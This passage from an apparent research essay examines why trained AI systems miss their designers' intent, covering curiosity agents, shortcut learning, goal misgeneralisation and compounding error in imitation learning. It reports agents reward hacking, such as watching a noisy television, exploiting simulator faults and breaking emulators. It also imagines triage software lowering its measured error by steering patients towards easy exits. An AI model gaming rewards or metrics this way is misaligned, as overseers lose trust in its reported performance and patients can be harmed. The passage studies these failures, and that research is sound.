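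Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of the same name, thinks the objection fails but insists that an organism's values do not reduce to its beliefs.

The defenders' first reply is enough for someone building an agent, but it leaves the designer with work to do. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark trace people's strong predictions to innate needs, habit and social learning. A new artificial agent has none of these unless its designers supply them or arrange for it to learn them.

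### Curiosity and the noisy television

A curious agent has the opposite drive. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested, the agent predicts what it will observe after each action, and its reward is how wrong it was:

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 simulated environments using only a curiosity reward. In about three-quarters of the Atari games, the agents scored more points than random play, and in Super Mario Bros. one discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because game designers tend to put new things where players make progress. Dying also returns the player to a familiar start, which earns little curiosity reward, so the agents avoided it. In a few games, where exploring did not lead to points, the agents did worse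 than random play.

An agent can learn to reduce prediction errors that come from ignorance, but not those that come from chance. Even a perfect model of a fair coin has an average error of log 2, or about 0.69, per toss, whereas the error on a familiar door falls to zero. An agent that seeks out prediction error should therefore prefer to keep tossing the coin forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a screen that shows random images.

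Burda and colleagues placed agents in a virtual maze of nine rooms, with a single reward for reaching the last. Agents given only that reward never got there, while those that were also curious usually learned to get there every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, the curious agents' learning slowed drastically, although some eventually reached the goal consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as a reward-hacking policy, which seems right, since the agent earns the curiosity reward without learning anything.

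*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested agents in a 30 × 30 grid. Each square in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each square in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the paper measured how well each agent's model predicted the half with fixed patterns. Agents that moved at random had an average error of 2.35. Agents rewarded for prediction error had an average error of 7.11, about the same as guessing grey for every pixel (7.07), so they had learned essentially nothing about that half.

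Rewarding the fall in error after each update, an idea from 1991, did better, with an error of 2.94, but was still worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang trained a second network to estimate how much error would remain on each square after learning, and subtracted that estimate from the reward. This lowered the error to 1.86. No one has yet shown that the method works outside a small grid where noise and pattern are so easy to separate.

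Earlier researchers tried restricting the agent's predictions to features of the world it could influence, so that it would ignore random events elsewhere. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails once the agent holds a noisy TV's remote control, because the noise then depends on its actions.

### Novelty search

Novelty search comes from evolutionary computing, where a program generates many candidate designs, keeps some and varies them to make the next generation. An ordinary search keeps the candidates closest to an objective, while novelty search keeps those whose behaviour is least like any already seen, as measured by features the designer picks.

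Ignoring the objective can help when progress towards it leads into a trap. In a maze with a dead end right beside the exit, a search that rewards robots for closeness to the exit fills the dead end with robots and discards any that turn back, although turning back is the only way out. A search that rewards new finishing positions soon runs out of them in the dead end and has to try other corridors. Burda and colleagues report that researchers in this field often found much more interesting solutions when they did not optimise only for the objective.

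The method depends heavily on how the designer decides whether two behaviours are different. On a 10 × 10 grid, comparing finishing positions gives only 100 behaviours to find. Comparing whole paths of 20 moves, with four directions at each move, gives about a trillion, and the search can keep finding new ones near the entrance almost indefinitely.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of an agent trained to play Pokémon Red by reinforcement learning, with novelty as the reward. The agent earned points whenever the screen differed enough from the most similar stored screen. It left the first room quickly, then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. The problem was easy to fix because anyone watching could see it. After the developer raised the threshold for counting a screen as different,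 the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

Faults in simulators are a particular hazard for agents that seek novelty. Dharna and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms have regularly surprised researchers and exposed constraints that nobody had anticipated. For example, a fault in simulated physics might let a body pass through the floor. A search for an objective would favour that body only if it scored better, but a search for novelty would favour it because no earlier body had behaved that way. Agents with other aims also break simulators. When Burda and colleagues had curious agents play both sides of Pong, the rallies became so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned. In a StarCraft II benchmark, agents trained on a reward broke the simulator after researchers had closed an earlier loophole.

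### Where the task comes back in

Active inference leaves most of the specification problem unsolved, because the preferred distribution still has to describe the task. Torresan and colleagues state that choosing this distribution corresponds to designing a reward function.

Curiosity and novelty search require the designer to specify much less. Burda and colleagues used one measure of surprise in dozens of games without describing any of them. But neither method is aimed at a particular task, so somebody has to specify the task in another way. In the maze, the reward for reaching the last room did this. With novelty search, a person may look through thousands of robots for one that walks. If that person chooses by distance travelled, they may well pick a robot that exploits a fault in the simulator to slide across the floor.

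## Whether the training data settle the behaviour

A behaviour cloner has no explicit reward to game, but its designers still rely on training examples to determine how it behaves. The examples do this only for the kinds of situation they were collected in. Several rules can fit the examples equally well but give different answers in other situations, and the rule the designers intended may not have a lower loss than the others.

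### Two rules, one dataset

Suppose a team trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs of wolves, all taken in snow, and 1,000 of huskies, all taken on grass. Classifying by the animal gets every photograph right, and so does classifying by whether there is snow. Held-out photographs from the same collection cannot distinguish the two rules either. In any set of wolf and husky photographs, the snow rule's accuracy is the share that show a wolf with snow or a husky without it.

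| New photographs | Animal rule | Snow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Half of each species in snow | 100% | 50% |
| Wolves on grass, huskies in snow | 100% | 0% |

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a real classifier that other researchers had deliberately trained on images of wolves in snow, and that identified wolves by the snow.

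A few exceptions in the training data help less than one might expect. If 20 of the 2,000 photographs break the pattern, the snow rule still scores 99%. *APT* (2026), a paper on robots, puts a limit on how much loss is at stake. It concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images v and a written instruction ℓ and learn from demonstrations to predict the robot's next action a. Ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable loss by

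H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once one has seen the scene. If a scene comes with one instruction 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, the right-hand side is only 0.056. *APT* argues that training drifts towards the policy that ignores the instruction, because that policy is simpler and costs almost nothing.

An ordinary test may not reveal the problem. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model with the instructions hidden and tried it on 24 simulated tasks. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions.

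### Reading the hospital instead of the lungs

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied it in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. X-rays labelled as pneumonia made up 34.2% of the Mount Sinai set and 1.2% of the NIH set.

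Each model's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from the two, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

The mixed score is higher than either of its parts because knowing the hospital helps to rank patients from different hospitals. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861. Networks could have used this information, since one trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, the gap between the internal score and the Indiana score disappeared.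 A tenfold difference in rates raised the internal score but did not improve the Indiana score.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) gives more direct evidence that networks read hospital markings. X-rays carry a small marker that shows left or right, and its style varies between hospitals. Developers of COVID-19 detectors had often taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. DeGrave and colleagues trained models on data collected this way, then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predictions shifted towards the class the new marker usually accompanied, and they shifted more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

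Testing at another hospital is therefore worthwhile, but it can miss shortcuts that work in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and that this difference was similar in both of their datasets.

Overfitting, which FAR AI's essay called relatively benign, usually shows up as a poor score on held-out data. Shortcuts are harder to detect because they can improve the held-out score, as they did for the model trained on both hospitals.

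### Equal scores, different behaviour

Recognising the hospital lowered the loss on the pooled X-rays, so training favoured it. In other cases, different rules give about the same loss, and chance can decide which one the model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. The paper compared 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters, among other things. Their scores varied less on the ordinary test than on stress tests, which use altered or unusual images.

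A robot experiment suggests how wide the spread can be. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained vision-language-action models on two tasks, always filming each from its own camera angle. They then swapped the angles and counted how often the robot attempted the task that went with the angle instead of the one in the instruction. They trained one model, SmolVLA-V1, with three seeds. Across these seeds, its success rate on the familiar pairings averaged 37%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. On the swapped pairings, it followed the camera angle 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Testing only the familiar pairings would have given little reason to prefer one of these models to another.

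### Braking because the brake light is on

Imitators of a sequence of actions face a further difficulty because the recordings contain the effects of the demonstrator's earlier actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined driving imitators. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both achieve a low training loss, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so it does not brake for a pedestrian. The second drives well despite having less information.

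Driving experiments show the same pattern as the brake light illustration. If a driver changes action once every 50 frames, a model that repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time and wrong whenever a decision is needed. A record of the car's recent positions reveals the previous action. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a team that trained imitators in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without such a record.

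| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The imitator that predicted the driver better drove worse, though the collision counts varied too widely for the exact ratio to mean much. De Haan and colleagues found the same thing in a more controlled test with the game Pong. When they printed the previous action on the screen, the imitator had a lower held-out loss but played worse.

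Researchers disagree about the cause of this failure. Some blame the feedback that begins when an imitator acts and its mistakes change what it sees next. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as a standing hazard of imitation learning. It also identifies a case that more data cannot fix, in which part of the network's required output is already in its input, so copying that part solves the imitation problem exactly.

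### The wrong goal from correct feedback

Shah and colleagues look at cases where the training feedback was correct, which addresses the objection that all these datasets were poor. In what they call goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in a new situation but uses that competence for something its designers did not intend. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally.

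In the main example, an agent in a simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent got no reward for following, although a separate part of its training taught it to predict where the partner was.

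The researchers then gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, even though its past rewards were among its inputs. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, partly because it could still get round obstacles. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck.

The language-model example involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher generally asked for the values it needed when an expression had one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt had said to give the value once all the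 variables were known, but the ten examples fitted a rule of always asking something first just as well. Gopher dates from 2021, and a current model would be unlikely to make this particular mistake.

A third case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. Agents trained on such levels run to the end and mostly ignore a coin placed in the middle.

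| System | Explicit reward? | What the designers wanted | What also fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifiers | No, labelled images | Detect disease | Recognise the hospital |
| Driving imitators | No, recorded driving | Respond to the road | Repeat the last action |
| Robot models | No, demonstrations | Follow the instruction | Follow the camera angle |
| Gopher | No, text prediction and ten examples | Ask for missing values | Always ask a question |
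| Sphere-visiting agent | Yes | Visit spheres in order | Follow the partner |
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Reach the coin | Reach the end of the level |

Whether the sphere and Gopher cases count as specification problems depends on the definition. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does). If the term covers only gaps between the ideal and design specifications, demonstrations can be said to circumvent specification problems, as Rudner and Toner say. The sphere and Gopher cases fall outside that definition because the gap is between the design and revealed specifications. They fit a broader definition, since the designers still failed to state what they wanted in a way that made the trained system do it.

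Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are poor evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Collecting examples that separate the rules

The obvious remedy is to collect examples on which the competing rules disagree. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues needed only a little variety. They placed the coin at random within the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

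Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tried this on a physical robot arm. They took π0, a model trained on large robot datasets, and fine-tuned it on two objects, each filmed from a different camera position. With the camera positions swapped, the model succeeded in 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised this to 75%, although the new data never showed the original objects from the swapped positions. Software-generated images of each scene from the other position raised success from 20% to 55%.

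Xing and colleagues also explain why variety within each collection is not enough. They measure how strongly the task and the irrelevant feature depend on each other on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large collections with no tasks or camera angles in common, the dependence is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of task and camera angle within each collection. With one task and one angle in each, C is 0 and the dependence is 1. With four tasks and four angles in each, in every combination, all four entropies are 2 bits, so C is 8 and the dependence falls to a third. It never reaches zero unless the collections overlap, and the third object supplied an overlap.

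More varied training data can make a system generalise worse if the variation is tied to the task. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, and the success rate on new pairings of task and angle fell to zero.

### Interventions and questions to the demonstrator

Another approach is to test the candidate rules by acting on them. de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work from any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets to find one that performed well. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, the method estimates each input's contribution instead of trying every subset. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. In Pong and one other Atari game, the method did as well as an imitator that had never seen the previous action. But it chose between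 subsets by the total reward each one earned, so using it brings an explicit reward back into training.

They also tried asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the candidate rules disagreed most. On the two control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method, in which the demonstrator labels situations the imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of questions on one task and tens of thousands on the other to do as well. Asking the demonstrator did not work in the Atari games. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* adds that nobody has shown that any known fix for causal confusion transfers from one instance to another.

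### Whether scale and broad pretraining help

Recent robot experiments give mixed support for the idea that a larger model with broader experience would learn the intended rule anyway. When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the camera angles, π0 and its successor π0.5 followed the angle rather than the instruction in 99% and 100% of trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of those trials. Neither the size of a model's vision-language component nor that component's benchmark scores predicted how prone the robot was to shortcuts.

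Earlier training on robot actions helped in one comparison. When the background colour revealed the task, SmolVLA never used it as a shortcut, while a version without that earlier training always did. But π0, which also had such training, took the shortcut every time.

Gerigk and colleagues could often remove the shortcut by changing the training. In their method, task scrubbing, a second network is trained to identify the task from the visual features, while training keeps altering those features so that it fails. This makes the instruction a more reliable indicator of the task than the visual features. On the swapped angles, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 48%, and it stopped following the camera. With π0.5, the method worked for two of three seeds, and the third model still followed the camera about 90% of the time.

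A model may also have the right information and not act on it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects after training and observed where six robot models reached. Five almost always reached for the old location, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. The parts of π0.5's network that process the object's name attended to its new position, yet the arm usually went to the old one.

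Zhang and colleagues then blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action, leaving only the route through the image. On a stricter count, reaches to the moved object rose from 29 to 64. Blocking the image route instead reduced them to zero. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object 199 times out of 200 without the direct route, so testing in those scenes did not reveal that the two routes could conflict. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a benchmark with moved objects.

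π0 and π0.5 share the same vision-language component, but only π0.5 kept this ability to locate a moved object after robot pretraining. That suggests the content of the pretraining matters. Xing and colleagues point out that π0.5's developers largely avoided the big pooled robot dataset and used more carefully controlled data.

Other recent models show similar weaknesses. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested GR00T-N1.6 on rearranged scenes where guessing would be right half the time. The model scored 100% on instructions that named a position but 5% on those that named a colour, because the word "red" triggered a learned movement, such as moving down. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that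 reached 69.1% on a benchmark of visual changes, 11.4 points above the best alternative, but still failed in almost a third of attempts.

Many of these tests use only a few tasks, and robot datasets are much less varied than the text that language models learn from. The tests show that pretraining does not guarantee that a system learns the intended rule, but the hospital cannot use them to estimate how often a text-based system would learn the wrong one.

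### The nurses' coloured flag

Suppose the nurses called a doctor in 50,000 of the million recorded cases, and the old messaging system had shown a red flag beside the patient's name in all of those cases and none of the others. The software could have learned to call a doctor when a message describes something dangerous, or when the flag appears. Its 0.2% disagreement rate with the nurses on held-out cases could be the same either way, because those cases have flags too.

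The hospital's new messaging system has no flags. If the software learned the flag rule, it will never call a doctor. That will be the right decision in the 95% of cases where no doctor is needed, but the software will miss every patient who needs one.

The supplier can check whether the software relies on the flags by running old cases through it with the flags removed. If it stops calling doctors, the hospital should show the same unflagged messages to nurses. If the nurses still call a doctor, the messages contain enough information on their own, and the supplier can retrain the software without the flags.

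But the nurses may not call a doctor either. They may have relied on the flag themselves, in which case the software correctly learned why they acted. Imitating their decisions more closely would then not help. The hospital would have to find out what triggered the flag, which might be a blood-pressure reading that the software never receives.

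## How small errors grow once the system acts

Removing the red flags from old cases would show which rule the software had learned, but nurses led all those conversations. After the purchase, the software's questions and advice will influence what patients say next. Suppose a patient mentions a tight chest, and the software asks about a repeat prescription where a nurse would have asked about the pain. The patient then talks about the prescription. Few of the nurses' conversations went this way, so the software has little to copy and is more likely to make another mistake, which makes the conversation even less like those in the records.

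Researchers call this compounding error. The system's actions shift the distribution of inputs it receives, so a test on held-out records cannot detect the shift, however many records there are.

### The classical bound

A step counts as wrong if a nurse would not have taken it. Let T be the number of steps in a case, and let ε be the average rate at which the software disagrees with the nurses in situations the nurses reached. If p_t is the disagreement rate at step t, then p₁ + … + p_T = Tε.

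Until its first mistake, the software is in a conversation that a nurse might have led. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most p_t. In the worst case every later step is wrong too, and there are never more than T of them:

expected wrong steps ≤ Σ p_t · T = T²ε

With 50 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.2%, the bound is 50² × 0.002 = 5, or an average of at most 5 wrong steps per case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give this bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that in some problems costs do grow with the square of the number of steps. The hospital would reach 5 if all the disagreement fell on the first step and the software never recovered, because a tenth of cases would then have 50 wrong steps each. If the disagreement were spread evenly over the steps, the average would be about 2.5.

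The bound on extra loss is much lower when mistakes can be corrected. If a nurse who took over right after a mistake could always limit the loss to u steps' worth, and the 0.2% error rate holds in conversations that the software leads, the total extra loss over T steps is at most uTε. This follows from handing the case to the software one step at a time, starting with the first step and leaving the rest to a nurse, because each handover adds at most u times the error rate at that step. If a mistake loses only the step itself, u is 1 and the total over 50 steps is at most 50 × 0.002 = 0.1.

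The supplier has not shown that either condition holds. It measured the 0.2% in nurses' conversations, and some mistakes cannot be corrected. If the software tells a patient with a heart attack to rest, a nurse who takes over a few steps later may be too late. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is 5 again.

### Letting the demonstrator correct the imitator

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to achieve a low error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. It works as follows:

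1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the developers train an imitator on the recording.
2. The imitator performs the task, and the developers record the situations it gets into. In early rounds the demonstrator may take some of the steps, because a poor imitator wanders into situations that a better one would never meet.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
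4. The developers add the labels to all the earlier data and train a new imitator on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best on validation runs.

The proof shows that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one version has an error rate of at most ε_N plus a term of order 1/T in the situations its own actions lead to. ε_N is the lowest average error that any single model in the class could achieve over all the situations visited. Over a whole case, the bound is Tε_N plus a constant. For the hospital, the constant could easily be larger than 0.1, although more rounds would shrink it. The proof also assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not generally have.

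DAgger often works well in practice. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), robots learned to fold a box and hang up a jacket from human demonstrations. Average progress through the tasks was 6.82% at first, 50.68% after one round of corrections and 79.77% after two. Each round got the robot further into the task, so the next round's corrections could deal with later failures. *Recova* (2026) reports that average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5%. In one of its tasks, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. A few corrections are sometimes enough. In *FlowDAgger* (2026), ten corrections raised a robot's success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%, though twenty raised its success at inserting a plug only from 60% to 72%.

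Folding a jacket badly does little harm, but early versions of the hospital's software could harm patients with their mistakes. If a nurse had to approve every reply before it was sent, patients would be safe, but the conversations would never reach the situations that the software's unchecked replies would have led to. Using actors in place of patients would avoid both problems, as long as the actors behaved like real patients.

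If developers using DAgger choose the final version by its disagreement rate in its own conversations, a version could also lower that rate by steering conversations towards easy cases, without imitating a nurse any better. For example, a version that ended every difficult exchange by telling the patient to ring the clinic might have a low rate, because the nurse's next step would then be easy to predict.

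### When a longer run does no harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, despite the T² bound, plain behaviour cloning need not be a poor method for long tasks if training uses the negative log-probability loss that language models also use. The two main conditions are that the problem is realisable, meaning that some model in the class matches the demonstrator exactly, and that the total payoff of a run stays between 0 and a fixed number R, however long the run is.

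Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the class contains M models and the developers have n recorded runs. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

demonstrator's average payoff − imitator's average payoff ≤ 8R · log(2M/δ) / n

T does not appear. M can depend on T if each step has its own model, but modern systems use the same network at every step.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. If the imitator and the demonstrator start from the same situation with the same random draws, their runs are identical until the first step at which they choose differently. The chance that they diverge at some point is the same whether we then follow the imitator or the demonstrator. The imitator's error in the demonstrator's situations therefore also limits its error in its own situations, with no extra factor of T. A run in which they diverge loses at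 most R, and minimising the log loss reduces the proportion of such runs to about log(M)/n.

With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate models, a million recorded cases, R = 1 and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.006 whether a case has 50 steps or 500. A large network can represent so many more models that counting them gives no useful bound. The theorem is better evidence about how error changes with the number of steps than about how large the error is in a particular product.

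Foster and colleagues lower the estimate of how many demonstrations training needs from order T² to order T when every step counts. They do not change the worst case for a given measured error, so the hospital calculation also stands. A disagreement rate of 0.2% per step allows a disagreement in up to 10% of cases. If a case earns one point for a good outcome, R is 1 and the loss is at most 0.1. If all 50 steps count separately, R is 50 and the loss is at most 5, as before.

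Nurses also differ, and the same nurse may vary from day to day. This randomness limits how often any predictor can be right. For such demonstrators, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and on the order of T² demonstrations can be necessary when every step counts.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The gap between imitator and demonstrator did not grow with the horizon, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. They also proved that, under their conditions, no interactive method can do better across all problems. They accept that interaction probably helps in practice, and say misspecification is one thing their result may not account for.

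### Continuous actions

The software can match a nurse exactly because it either calls a doctor or does not. A robot that has to turn a joint by 31.4 degrees will nearly always be slightly off. If every mismatch counts as an error, the robot's error rate is close to 100% even when each deviation is tiny. The bounds above are therefore useless here, and the important question is whether small deviations grow.

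They can grow exponentially, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved. They constructed a family of problems that look harmless. The demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably, and the physical system is stable, so the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially, with or without the demonstrator in control. An imitator can achieve a small error ε in the demonstrator's situations. Yet for any learning method that returns a simple imitator, there is a problem in the family where the error in use is at least of order

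1.05^T · ε

until it reaches a fixed ceiling. "Simple" means that the imitator responds smoothly to the current state alone and adds, at most, noise that does not depend on the state. At that rate an error of 1 mm becomes 11 mm after 50 steps, and after 200 steps it would be 17 metres without the ceiling.

The proof uses two possible worlds. In each, the demonstrator acts in a way that keeps the system steady but would unsettle it in the other world. The recordings do not show which world the imitator is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the demonstrator. Any simple imitator that fits the recordings risks amplifying its own errors in one of the worlds, whatever algorithm produced it.

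Developers can limit this growth of errors in several ways. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. For narrower data, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that do not require going back to the demonstrator repeatedly. The first is action chunking, in which the imitator predicts several actions at once and carries them out without new observations. If the system is stable on its own, a long enough chunk gives each error time to fade before the imitator can react badly to it. If the system is unstable, no method can succeed with ordinary demonstrations alone. Developers can then use the second remedy, which is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during some recordings so that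 the data show how the demonstrator recovers. On one simulated running robot, adding noise did about as well as more elaborate iterative methods.

Nearly all large robot-learning projects now use action chunking, but it is less clear that it works for the reason in the theorem. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with policies that choose one action at a time but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. In these simulated tests, the numbers are success rates:

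| Test | One action, latest observation | Chunks | One action, older observation | One action, observation of random age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Tool Hang, from Robomimic | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

An older observation was recorded when the robot had drifted less, so it is closer to what the imitator saw in training. Lazzati and colleagues proved that, in their setting, acting on older observations limits compounding errors as effectively as chunking does. They attribute the remaining difference on tasks such as Tool Hang to the chunked policy learning to predict across various time lags, which works like averaging several models.

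In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) think that reducing compounding error is the smaller part of why robots benefit from carrying out long chunks of actions without new observations. People who demonstrate a task remember their recent actions, while most robot policies receive only the last frame or two. When Zeng and colleagues used scripted demonstrators without memory, long chunks generally stopped helping. On a furniture-assembly task, removing the demonstrators' memory had a much larger effect than DAgger-style corrections. Policies given a long enough history performed best when they received a new observation after every action.

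It is also unclear how often the stability condition holds. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, disturbed one action at a time in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, by about the size of a trained policy's typical error, and measured whether the deviation grew. At most points, the deviation was too small or too variable to classify as growing or decaying. At the rest, it grew more often than it decayed, and giving the policy a new observation after each step rarely turned clear growth into clear decay.

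The exponential result concerns continuous actions, so it does not apply directly to software that picks words or menu options. Such software still faces the problem Zeng and colleagues describe, which is that an imitator without memory cannot match a demonstrator with memory, however much data the imitator gets.

### When no model fits the data

A problem is misspecified when no model in the class matches the source of the data. For example, the nurses may have heard a patient's breathing on an earlier call, while the software receives only text. Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that some model in the class does match. When that assumption fails, the horizon matters again, even for systems that only produce text.

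To measure the damage, let P(y) be the true probability of a whole output y and Q(y) the model's. The squared Hellinger distance is

h²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

It is 0 when the two agree everywhere and 2 when they never produce the same output. If someone scores outputs from 0 to 1, the average score under P and under Q can differ by at most h. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked how close training gets to the best model in the class:

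h²(truth, trained model) ≤ C · h²(truth, best model in the class) + sampling error

In a realisable problem the best model's distance is zero, so the factor C makes no difference. Under misspecification, ordinary next-token training can provably have a C proportional to H, the number of tokens, even if every model in the class is well behaved. If some models give zero probability to things that do happen, C can be infinite. Changing the loss for each token does not solve the problem, because any method that adds up these separate losses can have a C of order H. The data contain enough information to achieve a constant C, but the known method for doing so compares whole models against one another and is impractical.

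A small example in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows where the factor comes from. Every output is a string of H tokens, each 0 or 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1, which it uses in two contexts. As before, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

| | Common context | Rare context |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 1 − 1/H | 1/H |
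| Correct output | H tosses of a fair coin | H ones |
| Model's probability of a 1 | σ(θ/√H) | σ(θ) |

At θ = 0 the model gives every token a probability of one half, which is exactly right in the common context but very wrong in the rare one. The rare context makes up only 1/H of the data, so the squared distance is about 2/H.

Training settles on θ = 1 rather than θ = 0 because, on average, the change lowers the loss in the rare context by more than it raises it in the common one. Raising θ from 0 to 1 lowers the loss on each token in the rare context from 0.693 to 0.313. This reduction of 0.38 applies to each of H tokens in 1/H of the data, so it averages 0.38. In the common context, the same change adds about 1/(8H) to the loss on each token, or about 0.125 over H tokens.

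The model still almost never produces the right output in the rare context, because its probability of H ones is 0.73^H. Meanwhile it has become wrong in the common context. With H = 10,000, it produces 5,025 ones on average instead of 5,000, a shift of half a standard deviation. Working out the distances for three horizons gives:

| H | Best possible squared distance | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
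| 100 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.063 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.062 | 309 |

This failure arises because log loss adds up over tokens. A rare context can dominate training if the model fits it badly at every token, even though it can make at most 1/H of outputs wrong. The failure differs from the compounding error described earlier because it occurs with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and without the model ever reaching an unfamiliar situation.

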